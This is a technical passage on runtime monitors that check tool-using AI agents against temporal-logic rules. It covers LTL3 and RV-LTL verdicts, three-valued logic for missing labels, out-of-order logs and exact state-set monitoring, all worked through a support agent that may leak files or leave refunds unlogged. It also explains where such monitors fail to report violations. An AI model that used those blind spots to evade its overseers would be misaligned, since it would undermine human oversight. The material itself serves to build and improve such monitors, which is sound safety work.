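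In the worst case, the number of states in an exact monitor grows as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the rule, and Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that some rules need that many. Their implementation avoids the second exponential by carrying out steps 5 and 6 during the run, only for the states that the trace reaches. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) shows that deciding whether a prefix is good or bad is PSpace-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems, so no method is likely to be fast on every rule. For short rules like R2 the computation is trivial, and once the full machine exists, each new call takes one table lookup.

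### The support agent's run, call by call

The next table gives the LTL3 verdicts on the six calls. R2 has two columns, one for each possible value of e at call 2. That value does not affect R1 or R3.

| After call | R1 | R2 if e is false at call 2 | R2 if e is true at call 2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reads account) | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 2 (sends file) | inconclusive | inconclusive | violated | inconclusive |
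| 3 (records approval) | inconclusive | satisfied | violated | inconclusive |
| 4 (sends file outside) | inconclusive | satisfied | violated | inconclusive |
| 5 (issues refund) | inconclusive | satisfied | violated | inconclusive |
| 6 (logs refund) | inconclusive | satisfied | violated | inconclusive |

R1 and R3 have identical columns for different reasons. R1's machine has two states, inconclusive and violated, and a deletion at call 7 would move it to the violated state. R1 is a safety rule, so every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The monitor will never return "satisfied" on R1 for a compliant agent, but it will report a violation if the agent breaks the rule.

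R3 is inconclusive after every finite trace u. If the agent logs something at every later call, every refund has a log entry after it and R3 holds. If the agent instead issues refunds forever and never logs anything again, R3 fails. Both continuations are always possible, so u is neither good nor bad. R3's minimized machine therefore has one state, labeled "inconclusive".

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no further calls can turn it into a good or a bad one, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. R1 and R2 are monitorable, but R3 is not, because even the empty trace is ugly. A company can check whether a rule is monitorable before deployment by looking in the machine for an inconclusive state from which no path leads to a definite verdict.

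A rule can pass the check even if its monitor would never report some violations. For example, "R1 and R3", written as one rule, is monitorable because a deletion can always turn an undecided trace into a bad prefix, but the monitor would never report a missing log entry.

A runtime monitor will never reach a definite verdict on a rule like R3, but a company would still like to know after call 5 that a refund has no log entry yet. Amjad and colleagues' conclusion that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for such a rule is therefore right only about definite verdicts.

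### RV-LTL: presumably satisfied and presumably violated

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, address this with RV-LTL, short for Runtime Verification LTL. It keeps every definite verdict of LTL3 and splits "inconclusive" in two by asking whether the rule would hold if the run ended now:

- presumably satisfied, if LTL3 is inconclusive and the rule holds on the trace so far, taken as complete
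- presumably violated, if LTL3 is inconclusive and the rule fails on the trace so far, taken as complete

RV-LTL evaluates a trace as if it were complete, using an older two-valued version of LTL for finite traces. In that version, "eventually p" is true if p holds at some call already made, and "always p" is true if p holds at every call already made. "Next p" is false at the last call because there is no next call. A second operator, weak next, is true there. The monitor runs a machine for this finite-trace logic alongside the LTL3 machine and uses its verdict only when LTL3 is inconclusive.

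R3 is presumably satisfied after calls 1 to 4, because there is no refund to log. At call 5 the agent issues one. If the run ended there, the refund would have no log entry, so the verdict changes to "presumably violated". The log entry at call 6 changes it back. R3's RV-LTL machine has two states where its LTL3 machine had one. An unlogged refund moves it to "presumably violated", and a log entry returns it to "presumably satisfied". The machine does not count refunds, so if the agent issued three and logged only the last, the verdict would still return to "presumably satisfied". R3 requires only some log entry after each refund, and one entry can satisfy this for all three.

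R1 is presumably satisfied throughout the six calls, and so is R2 until it gets a definite verdict. RV-LTL also distinguishes the two forms of "until", which LTL3 could not do. After call 1, R2 is presumably satisfied, since a run that ended there would have sent nothing. The version with ordinary "until" would be presumably violated, since nobody has given the approval it requires.

The word "presumably" overstates these verdicts, which are not based on any estimate of what the agent will do. Under R3, an agent that has logged each of its last thousand refunds at the very next call would still get "presumably violated" after every refund. "A log entry is outstanding" would be a more accurate name for that verdict. The verdict can also depend only on when the observation ends. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) gives the example of a light that flashes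 on and off under a rule that it must keep coming on. The presumptive verdict is negative whenever the observation ends with the light off, even though the light is following the rule.

These verdicts matter more when a run can end. LTL3 assumes that another call always follows, which suits a server better than an agent that finishes its task. Suppose the company tightened R3 to require a log entry at the call directly after each refund, and the agent stopped right after a refund. LTL3 would stay inconclusive permanently, because the call that could have broken the rule never happened. RV-LTL would return "presumably violated", and if the monitor has a reliable signal that the run is over, it can treat that verdict as final. Some systems for agents use the finite-trace reading from the start. For example, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compiles each rule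 into an automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces on which the rule holds.

### Impartiality and anticipation

Bauer and colleagues derive RV-LTL from four requirements. Two of them, impartiality and anticipation, determine exactly when a monitor should return "satisfied" or "violated". Impartiality forbids a definite verdict while some continuation of the run could still lead to the opposite one. Anticipation requires a definite verdict as soon as every continuation would lead to the same one. Both LTL3 and RV-LTL meet these two requirements.

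No two-valued logic can be impartial, because it must evaluate every run to true or false, even when the outcome is still open. The finite-trace logic inside RV-LTL makes R3 false after call 5 and true after call 6. A monitor that reported those values as final would report a violation after call 5 and retract it after call 6.

Anticipation is especially valuable to a gatekeeper. As long as the verdict is not "violated", some continuation still satisfies the rule, so a gatekeeper that blocks every call leading to "violated" never lets the agent reach a point where compliance is logically impossible. With the closed refund log, it would block the refund. A monitor without anticipation would allow the refund, and the agent would then be required to write a log entry that it is forbidden to write. The guarantee is only that the labels permit some compliant continuation, and the agent may lack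 the tools or competence to carry it out.

The other two requirements deal with "next" at the end of a trace and with negation. The negation requirement is that a rule and its negation receive opposite verdicts. LTL3 does not meet it, because R3 and "not R3" are both inconclusive after every trace. RV-LTL instead calls one presumably satisfied and the other presumably violated.

### No input for an unknown label

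Both logics assume that the labels are complete. Bauer and colleagues define each position of a trace as the set of propositions that are true there, so, as in TRAC, an absent proposition counts as false. With the support agent's five propositions, a call can be any of 32 sets, and a machine has a transition for each. Call 2, with e unknown and everything else false, could be either the empty set or the set containing only e, so the machine, like progression, cannot take a step until someone picks one.

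If the monitor's software leaves e out, R2's machine stays in waiting after call 2 and returns "inconclusive". The machine would return the same verdict if the labeler had been certain that the address belonged to the company, because the verdict reflects only that the run is unfinished, not that the call was unreadable. At call 3 the approval moves the machine to done, which gives the same unsupported "satisfied" as TRAC.

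RV-LTL does no better, returning "presumably satisfied" after call 2 and "satisfied" after call 3. Other designs use verdicts that record the cause of the doubt, but dividing "inconclusive" into more verdicts doesn't help while the machine's input can only be true or false. The software replaces the unknown label with a definite one before the machine reads call 2.

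## How one unknown label passes through temporal operators

A monitor can avoid that replacement by keeping U as a value, but it then needs a way to combine U with T and F, both within one call and across a whole run. Suppose for now that the run is over, so no future call can add doubt. A rule's value on the complete trace is T if the run satisfied it, F if the run broke it, and U if a missing label leaves the verdict inconclusive.

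### The strong Kleene tables

The usual rules come from the logician Stephen Kleene and go by the name of strong Kleene logic.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | U | F | U | T | U |
| T | F | F | F | T | F |
| U | T | U | U | T | T |
| U | U | U | U | U | U |
| U | F | U | F | U | U |
| F | T | T | F | T | T |
| F | U | T | F | U | T |
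| F | F | T | F | F | T |

An entry is T if every way of replacing each U with T or F gives T in ordinary two-valued logic, F if every way gives F, and U otherwise. "F and U" is F because "and" is false whenever either part is false. "T and U" is U because the result depends on the missing value.

The tables are easier to remember with the values ordered F < U < T. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. "Not" swaps T and F and leaves U alone, and "A implies B" is the higher of "not A" and B. The database language SQL uses the same tables for "not", "and" and "or" when a comparison involves a missing value.

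### Łukasiewicz and weak Kleene logic

Jan Łukasiewicz had earlier proposed a three-valued logic for statements about an undetermined future. It differs from Kleene's mainly in that "U implies U" is T rather than U, according to *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers* (Bellanger, Garoche and colleagues, 2023).

Łukasiewicz's choice would be a mistake in a monitor. Suppose the labeler cannot tell whether call 5 issued a refund or whether call 6 logged one. R3 then depends on "U implies U" at call 5. Łukasiewicz's table makes this T, though the agent may have issued a refund and logged nothing. If the company later confirmed the refund and found no log entry, the value would change from T to F. T would be right if both sides were the same unknown fact, since "r implies r" is always true, but the table's result depends only on the two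 values, not on which facts they represent.

Weak Kleene logic errs the other way, because any U makes the whole result U, even in "F and U". Dmitry Bochvar introduced these tables in 1938 to analyze paradoxes, and his third value meant "meaningless". A sentence with a meaningless part is arguably meaningless as a whole, but a missing label doesn't make e meaningless. The address in call 2 has an owner, so e is either true or false there, even though the labeler can't determine which. Under the weak tables, one unreadable address would leave R2 inconclusive for the whole run, even if a later call clearly showed the agent leaking a file.

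Strong Kleene logic fits a missing label because each connective returns true or false exactly when its known inputs determine the result. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) calls these connectives the tightest sound extension of ordinary logic to partial information. Any truth table with more definite entries would be wrong for some value of the missing input.

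### "Always" as a minimum, "eventually" as a maximum

On a finished trace, "always p" uses "and" to combine the values of p at all the calls, so its value is their minimum. "Eventually p" uses "or" to combine them, so its value is their maximum.

For "p until q", each call j gives a candidate value, which is the minimum of q at call j and p at every earlier call. The value of "p until q" is the maximum of these candidates over all j. Weak until adds one more candidate, the value of "always p".

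Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2023), in *3vLTL*, define the same operator by conditions that are easier to check by eye. "p until q" is T if q is T at some call and p is T at every call before it. It is F if q is F at every call, or if p is F at some call and q is F at that call and all earlier ones. Otherwise it is U. Their tool is for model checking, which examines a system's design before it runs. A missing label fits their use of the third value, which represents imperfect information about the system. They point out that runtime monitors usually use the third value differently, to avoid giving a verdict that future events could change.

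A monitor need not search the whole trace for each of these values, because it can work them out one call at a time. Write v(i, φ) for the value of formula φ at call i:

- v(i, G p) = min( v(i, p), v(i+1, G p) )
- v(i, F p) = max( v(i, p), v(i+1, F p) )
- v(i, p until q) = max( v(i, q), min( v(i, p), v(i+1, p until q) ) )
- v(i, p W q) = max( v(i, q), min( v(i, p), v(i+1, p W q) ) )
- v(i, once p) = max( v(i, p), v(i−1, once p) )

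The first four operators are evaluated backwards from the end of the trace. At the position just past the last call, "always" and weak until start from T, and "eventually" and "until" start from F. The past operator "once p" means that p holds now or held at some earlier call, so it is evaluated forwards, starting from F before the first call. The clauses for the future operators have the same form as TRAC's progression rules, with "max" for "or" and "min" for "and", but they accept a U where progression needed someone to choose T or F.

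Software that handles only true and false can still compute these values. In two-valued logic, a formula is false whenever it is not true, so one computation is enough. With the unknown value U, a formula that is not certainly true may not be certainly false either, so Belardinelli and colleagues add a separate rule for the negation of "until". Under this rule, "p until q" is certainly false at a call if q is certainly false there and either p is certainly false there or "p until q" is certainly false at the next call. The extra cases make the automata larger. Their automaton for "next a" has nine states, while the ordinary construction would give four.

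Bellanger and colleagues also split each temporal operator into two true-or-false checks, one for "certainly satisfied" and one for "certainly violated". The operator returns U when neither check succeeds. They used a model checker to prove each operator correct against its original definition. In their system every individual fact is known, and U arises only because part of the run has not happened yet.

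### The support agent with a missing label

R2, "(not e) W a", forbids sending customer data outside before a person approves. The next table gives R2's value at each call in three versions of the support agent's run, starting from the last call. The value at call 1 is the result for the whole run.

| Call | Recipient unclear at call 2, approval at call 3 | Recipient unclear only at call 4, approval at call 3 | Recipient unclear at call 2, no approval |
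|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | T | T | T |
| 5 | T | T | T |
| 4 | F | U | F |
| 3 | T | T | F |
| 2 | U | T | F |
| 1 | U | T | F |

The left-hand version is the original run. Call 4 sends a file outside and records no approval, so R2 would be F if the run began there. The approval at call 3 makes the value T there, whatever follows. At call 2, "not e" is U, a is F and the value at the next call is T, so the result is max(F, min(U, T)) = U. Call 1 sends nothing, so the value stays U, and R2 is U for the whole run. No further call can change this, because later calls could affect the result only through the value at call 3, which the approval fixes at T. The rule can be settled only by finding out who owns the address.

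In the middle version, the address at call 2 belongs to the company, but the labeler fails to identify the recipient at call 4. The resulting U doesn't affect the verdict. R2 is satisfied because the approval at call 3 is T, and no value is higher than T. The monitor could have skipped identifying the second file's recipient and saved the cost of a language model query.

On the right, nobody approves anything. Call 4 sends data outside, so the value is F at calls 3 and 4. At call 2 it is max(F, min(U, F)) = F. If the address was foreign, the agent broke R2 at call 2, otherwise at call 4. The monitor can report a violation with confidence, although it cannot tell which call first broke the rule.

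An unclear approval has a different effect from an unclear recipient. Suppose the address at call 2 belongs to the company, but the labeler cannot tell whether the message at call 3 was an approval. Call 4 then sends a file outside the company. The value at call 3 is max(U, min(T, F)) = U, so R2 is U for the run. If the labeler had marked the approval as false, the verdict would have been a violation.

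R3 requires a log entry after every refund. Suppose the labeler cannot tell whether call 2 also triggered a refund, so r is U there. The log entry at call 6 makes "eventually l" T at call 2, and "U implies T" is T. The missing label doesn't affect this value because an entry follows either way. Without any log entry, the value at call 2 would be "U implies F", which is U. The value at call 5, where the refund is known, would be "T implies F", which is F. R3's value is the lower of the two, F, so the run would violate R3.

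For R1, "always not d", a single unknown d rules out T. The minimum over the run cannot rise above U, however many harmless calls follow, though a deletion at any other call still lowers it to F. Under rules of this form, longer runs are therefore more likely to end inconclusive. If a labeler abstained on 1% of calls, independently, a run of 100 harmless calls would have no unknown d with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Nearly two thirds of compliant runs of that length would end with R1 inconclusive. A company with such a rule should label d with ordinary code if it can, for instance from the name of the tool.

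### Masked, overridden or permanent

These runs differ in how the other labels affect the U. An unknown label is masked if the labels up to and including its own call already settle the formula, overridden if a later call settles it, and permanent if no later call does. The table assumes every other label is definite.

| Formula and missing label | Masked if | Overridden if | Permanent if |
|---|---|---|---|
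| X p, with p unknown at the next call | never | never | always |
| G p, with p unknown | p was false earlier | p is false later (result F) | the run ends with p false nowhere |
| F p, with p unknown | p was true earlier | p is true later (result T) | the run ends with p true nowhere |
| p W q, with p unknown | q is true at that call, or an earlier call settled the formula | p fails later, before q comes (result F) | q comes before p fails, or the run ends with neither |
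| p W q, with q unknown | an earlier call settled the formula | p holds until q comes or the run ends (result T) | p fails at that call or later, before a known q |
| once p, with p unknown | p was true earlier | p is true later (result T from then on) | the run ends with p true nowhere |

The entries for "weak until" also hold for ordinary "until", unless the run ends before q is observed. In that case, an unknown p gives F, and an unknown q gives U because the unreadable call may have satisfied the formula.

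For R2, a monitor that runs alongside the agent can avoid working backwards from the end by using the past-time operator "once". "No sending before an approval" is the same requirement as "every call that sends data has an approval at that call or earlier", or G(e implies once a). The two forms have the same value even when labels are missing. The monitor stores only the current value of "once a" and the lowest value so far of "e implies once a". After call 2 of the original run, "once a" is F and "U implies F" lowers the running minimum to U. At call 3 "once a" becomes T and stays T, so later sending cannot lower the minimum, which remains U.

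### Why a late label cannot reverse a definite result

Companies sometimes obtain a label later, for example by asking a domain's owner who uses a particular address. Before a monitor acts on a definite result, its designer needs to know that such a label cannot change that result. Strong Kleene logic provably guarantees this.

*Claim.* If some U labels in a finished trace are replaced by T or F, every formula that already had the value T or F at a given call keeps that value there.

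*Proof.* Start with the smallest formulas and build up.

- A single proposition: the replacement changes only U labels, so a proposition that was T or F is unaffected.
- "Not A": if this was definite, A was definite and keeps its value, so "not A" does too.
- "A and B": if this was T, both parts were T and both stay T. If it was F, at least one part was F. That part stays F, and one F is enough.
- "A or B": the same argument works with T and F exchanged. "A implies B" is "not A, or B", so it needs no argument of its own.
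- Temporal operators: on a finished trace each is a finite combination of minimums and maximums of its parts at particular calls. The arguments for "and" and "or" therefore apply as many times as the formula requires.

This property is called monotonicity in information. Replacing every U with true or false produces an ordinary two-valued trace, called a completion. A definite result under strong Kleene logic is therefore the correct two-valued answer on every completion. The converse fails, because the value can remain U even when every completion gives the same answer.

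The claim covers missing labels that are later filled in, but not existing labels that are later corrected. If a language model first labels e as F and a person later changes it to T, R2 can go from satisfied to violated. The claim also doesn't cover conditions about whether the label is missing. The condition in "If e is unknown, ask a person" is true while the label is missing and false once it arrives, so conditions like this belong in the blocking policy, not in the temporal rule.

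### A monitor for late and lost messages

The most complete treatment of gaps in a monitor's knowledge comes from distributed systems, where messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) presents a monitor for such systems. Its rules use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "eventually" and "until". One rule requires a bank to report any transaction above $2,000 within three seconds. The paper also extends the logic so that a rule can store a value from one event, such as a customer's number, and compare it with later events.

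A lost message leaves a larger gap than a missing label. At call 2 of the support agent's run, the monitor knows that a call took place and lacks one fact about it. If the message about a call goes missing, the monitor does not know whether there was a call at all. Basin and colleagues therefore start with a single gap that stretches from time zero into the indefinite future, and let three kinds of update shrink it:

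1. A message reports an event at a certain time. The monitor splits the gap there, which leaves a known moment with a smaller gap on each side.
2. The monitor learns that nothing happened during a gap and removes it. Numbered messages make this possible, since a component that sent messages 7 and 8 did nothing in between.
3. The monitor learns a fact about a known moment and replaces a U by T or F.

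Information about who owns an address would arrive as an update of the last kind. The other two kinds are useful when several tool servers keep separate logs and some arrive late.

Temporal operators must allow for events that may fall inside a gap in the record. Suppose a rule requires a log entry within ten seconds of each refund, and the logging server's messages are delayed. If ten seconds pass and no entry has arrived, the possible entry counts as U while the gap is open, so the rule is also U. A monitor that treated its record as complete would report a violation at this point. When the message numbers show that no entry is missing, the gap closes and the rule's value becomes F. Basin and colleagues prove that these updates, too, never change a definite result.

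Their monitor avoids recomputing everything by keeping a formula for each part of the rule at each moment or gap. The formula contains only what is still undetermined. When a message arrives, the monitor inserts the new value, simplifies the formula, and passes any definite result to the larger parts that depend on it. It reports a verdict as soon as the whole rule has a definite value at some moment.

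Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in an earlier version of the work, *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, point out that the leftover formula also identifies the causes of the doubt. For R2 after call 3, the formula would be "not e at call 2". From this a reviewer can see exactly which question to answer, rather than only that something is missing, as with a bare U.

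Monotonicity also makes crashes less dangerous. A restarted monitor begins with one large gap, as if it had never received a message. Every definite verdict it then returns is still correct. If it saved its earlier messages, it can replay them in any order to recover the information it lost.

Basin and colleagues tested a prototype on a desktop computer, using artificial bank logs that each covered 60 seconds. For rules without stored data values, such as R1 to R3, it handled several thousand events per second, and scrambling the message order made little difference. For rules that compared customers or transactions, it handled hundreds of events per second, and the hardest of these rules needed up to almost a gigabyte of memory when messages arrived badly out of order. MonPoly, the monitor that *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used, was up to a thousand times faster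 on such rules. But MonPoly accepts events only in the right order, and it waits for a rule's whole time window to pass before it reports a violation that the prototype would report at once.

An agent rarely makes more than a few tool calls per second, so either speed would be enough, and a language-model labeler would probably take far longer than the temporal reasoning. Basin and colleagues also assume that the components report correctly and never contradict each other. This condition is harder to meet, because language-model labelers sometimes contradict themselves. A monitor of this kind should therefore keep each definite label as first received, or recompute the affected rules from the start if somebody corrects one.

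### When the order of events is unknown

A log can also contain every event and still leave a rule undecided if it does not record the order of events. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues studied this problem in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, for a proposed medical device "black box" that saves a snapshot at regular intervals. If one quantity changes once between two snapshots and another changes three times, the recording may be consistent with four orders of events.

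Their algorithm checks past-time rules, built from "once", "always in the past" and "since", the backward-looking counterpart of weak until. It works through the recording one interval at a time:

1. Keep the value (T, F or U) that each part of the rule had at the end of the previous interval.
2. For every order of events that fits the new snapshot, update these values event by event, with the same kind of one-step rule as for "once" above.
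3. If all the orders give a part the same value, store that value. If they differ, store U.

The same problem can arise when an agent makes several tool calls in parallel. If a log shows only that an approval and a file transfer happened within the same second, and there was no earlier approval, R2 is T in one order and F in the other. The monitor would store U even though it could label both calls.

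Wang and colleagues tested 625 randomly generated rules on 40 random recordings of 20 intervals each, a total of 25,000 combinations. Of these, 15.61% ended in U. The rule's value was U at some point in 7,129 combinations, and in 3,660 of them (51.34%) it then stayed U to the end. Rules about what may happen between two particular events were the most likely to stay U. As the minimum predicts, the values of the simplest rules, such as "p was always true", could go from T to U and from U to F, but never back.

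We can infer little about agents from the percentages, because both the rules and the recordings were random and the only doubt was about the order of events inside one interval. The recorder knew the device's exact state at the end of each interval, whereas no later snapshot fills the gap left when a labeler abstains. The persistence of U is more likely to carry over to agents, because each new value is computed from the stored one, and a stored U remains until a later event masks or overrides it.

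Checking every possible order is also slow, because the number of orders grows exponentially with the number of events in an interval. This step took 97.7% of the running time in the experiment, which finished within seven hours on an ordinary desktop of the time. For a handful of parallel tool calls, the check would take negligible time.

### A neural network with three-valued memory

The monitors described so far compute their verdicts from a written rule. Damera and colleagues instead train a recurrent neural network, which reads a run step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. Ordinary recurrent networks have no built-in way to represent a missing input, and losing a sensor can flip their verdict from safe to unsafe. This network represents false, unknown and true as −1, 0 and +1. After training, they convert each neuron into a two-input logic gate with a fixed three-valued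 truth table.

There are 19,683 possible gates of this type. Damera and colleagues sort them by two orderings of the values. In the truth order, F is below U and U is below T, and gates that respect this order keep the network's memory stable. In the information order, U is below both T and F, which are not comparable with each other. Gates that respect this order have the monotonicity property proved above. The truth order is respected by 175 gates, the information order by 197, and both orders by 20.

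The 20 include "and" and "or", the only gates the memory needs for "always", "eventually" and "until". For "always p", the network can store "p now and the old memory", which is a running minimum. For "eventually p", it can store "p now or the old memory", which is a running maximum. If every gate in the network respects the information order, hiding an input can turn a definite verdict into U but can never reverse it.

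The trained networks did not fully meet this condition. Only 76–86% of their gates were among the 20, because forcing every gate into that set reduced accuracy too much. Damera and colleagues tested the networks on 816 runs of a simulated robot in a maze, with six rules about safety and reaching a goal. They trained one version on verdicts computed from the exact sensor readings, and the other on verdicts computed after rounding each reading to true, false or unknown, so its training examples contained more unknowns.

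| | Trained on exact readings | Trained on rounded readings | Ordinary recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 69.8% | 64.0% | 71.4% |
| Verdict not reversed when one input was hidden | 91.7% | 96.7% | 91.3% |
| Comparisons that respected monotonicity, over all sets of hidden inputs | 85.4% | 93.0% | not applicable |

Training on rounded readings made the network more cautious but somewhat less accurate. In 7% of the comparisons, a verdict still reversed when the network had less information. The version trained on exact readings was barely better than the ordinary network when one input was hidden, so three-valued gates alone do not provide much protection.

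Unlike a minimum or maximum, the network can predict how rules about the next few steps will turn out. A calculator that used only the steps so far got 38.2% of those verdicts right. The network's predictions could give a company an early warning. For deciding whether an agent has already broken R2, the written rule needs no training, and strong Kleene logic always respects monotonicity.

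## Exact verdicts from every possible value of the missing labels

Strong Kleene logic can return U even when every completion of a trace gives the same answer. An exact verdict avoids this by checking the completions themselves, together with the continuations that LTL3 already considers. If u is the trace so far and φ is the rule, the exact verdict is:

- satisfied, if φ holds on every infinite trace that begins with a completion of u
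- violated, if φ holds on no such trace
- inconclusive, otherwise

If u has no unknown labels, its only completion is itself, and the exact verdict is the LTL3 verdict. A finished trace has no continuations, so its exact value is T if every completion satisfies the rule, F if none do, and U if only some do.

### Where strong Kleene logic loses precision

Suppose the company adds a rule for file transfers, "(outside and approved) or (not outside and logged)". For one transfer, the labeler knows that a person approved it and that the system logged it, but not whether the recipient is outside the company. Each half of the rule is then "U and T", which is U, so the whole rule is "U or U", which is also U. But the transfer complies either way, because the first half is true if the recipient is outside the company and the second half is true if not.

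The Kleene tables miss this because they combine values without tracking where those values came from. One U is the value of a label and the other is the value of its negation, so they can't both turn out false. The same happens over time with "eventually p, or always not p", which is true of every trace. If p is unknown at one call and false at all the others, both halves are U, so the tables give U for the whole formula.

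Violations can go unreported for the same reason. A monitor might check R3 together with the rule against writing to a closed refund log. The agent closes the log, issues a refund, and makes one last call that may or may not have been a log entry. If it was, the agent wrote to a closed log, and if it wasn't, the refund has no entry. The agent broke the combined rule in both cases, but under Kleene logic each part is U, so the combined verdict is also U.

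Sometimes rewording the rule is enough to get the exact verdict. Adding a third option, "or (approved and logged)", to the transfer rule changes nothing in two-valued logic, since any transfer that is both approved and logged already complies. Under Kleene logic, however, the new option is T and makes the whole rule T. *Thorough Checking Revisited* proves that for temporal formulas in a certain disjunctive form, step-by-step evaluation, which takes little computation, always gives the exact answer. But the reworded rule can be much longer than the original.

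### Thorough semantics and its cost

*Generalized Model Checking* (Bruns and Godefroid, 2000) introduced this exact reading for three-valued temporal logic. It defines a formula as unknown only if some completion satisfies it and another violates it. Later papers call this the thorough semantics. It comes from model checking, where the incomplete object is a description of a whole system with many possible runs rather than the record of one run.

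*LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* (Godefroid and Piterman, 2009) gives the example of a short program that calls an unknown function f. The program sets x to twice f(x) and y to f(y), so x is always even and y could be odd or even. The rule requires y to be odd after this step, and x to be odd whenever y is. No choice of f can satisfy both requirements, but ordinary three-valued checking returns "unknown". A common alternative is to analyze the code of f and refine the description step by step, which can take a lot of computation and may never finish.

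To find the thorough value, a checker first tests whether any completion satisfies the rule. If none does, the value is F. Otherwise, the checker tests whether any completion violates the rule. The value is U if one does and T if none does.

Godefroid and Piterman proved that the general problem of finding a satisfying completion is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of an LTL rule, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Bruns and Godefroid had claimed a single exponential, but their proof used a nondeterministic automaton where only a deterministic one works. The problem is somewhat easier, and needs exponential memory, if each run of the system may fill in the missing labels in its own way instead of all runs sharing one completion. The size of the system affects the running time less than the length of the rule does, with linear growth for safety rules such as R1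 and R2 and quadratic growth for rules of R3's form.

A monitor has an easier task because it checks only one run, but exact checking can still be hard if the rule is long and complicated. When a finished trace has one call and all its labels are unknown, deciding whether any values for those labels satisfy the rule is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which has no known fast general method. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2005) pointed out in *How Thorough is Thorough Enough?* that the thorough check takes much more computation than the ordinary one, and that nobody had established how often it helps. The thorough check never helps for a large class of rules on finished traces.

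### Rules that lose nothing

A proposition has positive polarity in a rule if making it true can only help satisfy the rule, and negative polarity if making it true can only help violate it. The rule's wording usually shows the polarity. An occurrence is positive under an even number of negations and negative under an odd number, counting the left side of "implies" as one negation. In the transfer rule, "outside" occurs once with each polarity.

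When every proposition in a rule occurs with only one polarity, the worst completion for that rule sets each unknown label to false if its proposition occurs positively and to true if it occurs negatively.

*Claim.* If every proposition in a rule occurs with only one polarity, then the rule's Kleene value on a finished trace is T exactly when the worst completion satisfies the rule.

*Proof.*

1. Move every "not" inward until it stands directly before a proposition, so that "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", for example. The Kleene tables obey these laws, so the rule's value does not change. Temporal operators are minimums and maximums on a finished trace, and they follow the same laws.
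2. The rule is now a combination of minimums and maximums over items of the form "p at call i" or "not p at call i". The worst completion changes every item with the value U to F and leaves the rest alone. It can do so consistently, because no proposition appears both with and without a "not".
3. Let h be the function that sends T to T and both U and F to F. It preserves the order F < U < T, so applying h before or after taking a minimum or a maximum gives the same result. The rule's value on the worst completion is therefore h of its Kleene value, which is T only if the Kleene value is T.

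The same argument applies to the best completion, which changes every unknown item to T and violates the rule exactly when the Kleene value is F. So if the Kleene value is U, the worst completion violates the rule and the best one satisfies it, which makes U the exact answer.

All three of the company's rules qualify. In R1, "always not d", d is negative. In R2, "(not e) W a", e is negative and a is positive. In R3, "always (r implies eventually l)", r is negative and l is positive. A single rule combining all three would also qualify, because they share no propositions. The rule about the closed log breaks the pattern because it forbids log entries that R3 requires.

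Bruns and Godefroid also showed that ordinary three-valued checking reduces to two checks in two-valued logic, and the proof above suggests how. One check treats every unknown item as false, and the other treats them all as true. For the transfer rule, the first check would have to treat both "outside" and "not outside" as false at the same call. No completion does that, which is why ordinary three-valued checking loses precision.

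### Tracking sets of monitor states

For rules with mixed polarity, or runs that are still going, a monitor can compute the exact verdict with the LTL3 machine it already has. It keeps a set of states instead of a single state:

1. Begin with a set that contains only the machine's start state.
2. At each call, list every letter that agrees with the known labels. A letter is a full assignment of true and false to the propositions.
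3. From every state in the current set, follow the transition for every listed letter, and keep all the states reached.
4. Return "satisfied" if every state in the new set has that verdict, "violated" if every state has that one, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

For R2, whose machine has the states waiting, done and broken, the table shows the set after each call of the original run. The last column shows what happens if nobody approves.

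| After call | Original run | Same run without the approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reads account) | waiting | waiting |
| 2 (sends file, recipient unclear) | waiting or broken | waiting or broken |
| 3 (records approval) | done or broken | waiting or broken |
| 4 (sends file outside) | done or broken | broken |
| 5 (issues refund) | done or broken | broken |
| 6 (logs refund) | done or broken | broken |

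The verdict on the original run is inconclusive throughout. Without the approval, the file sent at call 4 moves the machine from waiting to broken. Broken is then the only possible state, so the monitor reports a violation.

The verdicts are exact because the set always contains precisely the states that the machine would reach on the different completions. This is true at the start, and each step preserves it. Each state's verdict takes every continuation into account, so a definite verdict shared by all the states holds for every completion and every continuation. Polarity does not matter. For example, the machine for "eventually p, or always not p" has only one state, labeled "satisfied", so an unknown label cannot change the verdict.

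A later labeled call can also reduce the set of possible states to one. If the labeler cannot tell whether call 2 issued a refund, R3's RV-LTL machine may be in either of its two states, but the known refund at call 5 takes it to "presumably violated" from either one.

If the machine has n states and k labels are unknown at a call, the monitor tries 2^k letters from each state, so the call takes at most n × 2^k steps. If all five of the support agent's labels were unknown, there would be 32 letters, but R2 depends only on e and a, so its monitor never tries more than four from each state. The number of completions over the whole run doesn't affect this bound. If one label were unknown at each of 100 calls, the run would have 2^100 completions, but R2's set would still contain at most three states.

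The monitor can also do this work in advance by treating each possible set of states as one state of a larger machine. R2 has seven non-empty sets, and e and a have nine combinations of T, F and U, so a table of 63 entries covers every case. A machine with n states can need up to 2^n − 1 sets, so the table becomes impractical for large rules.

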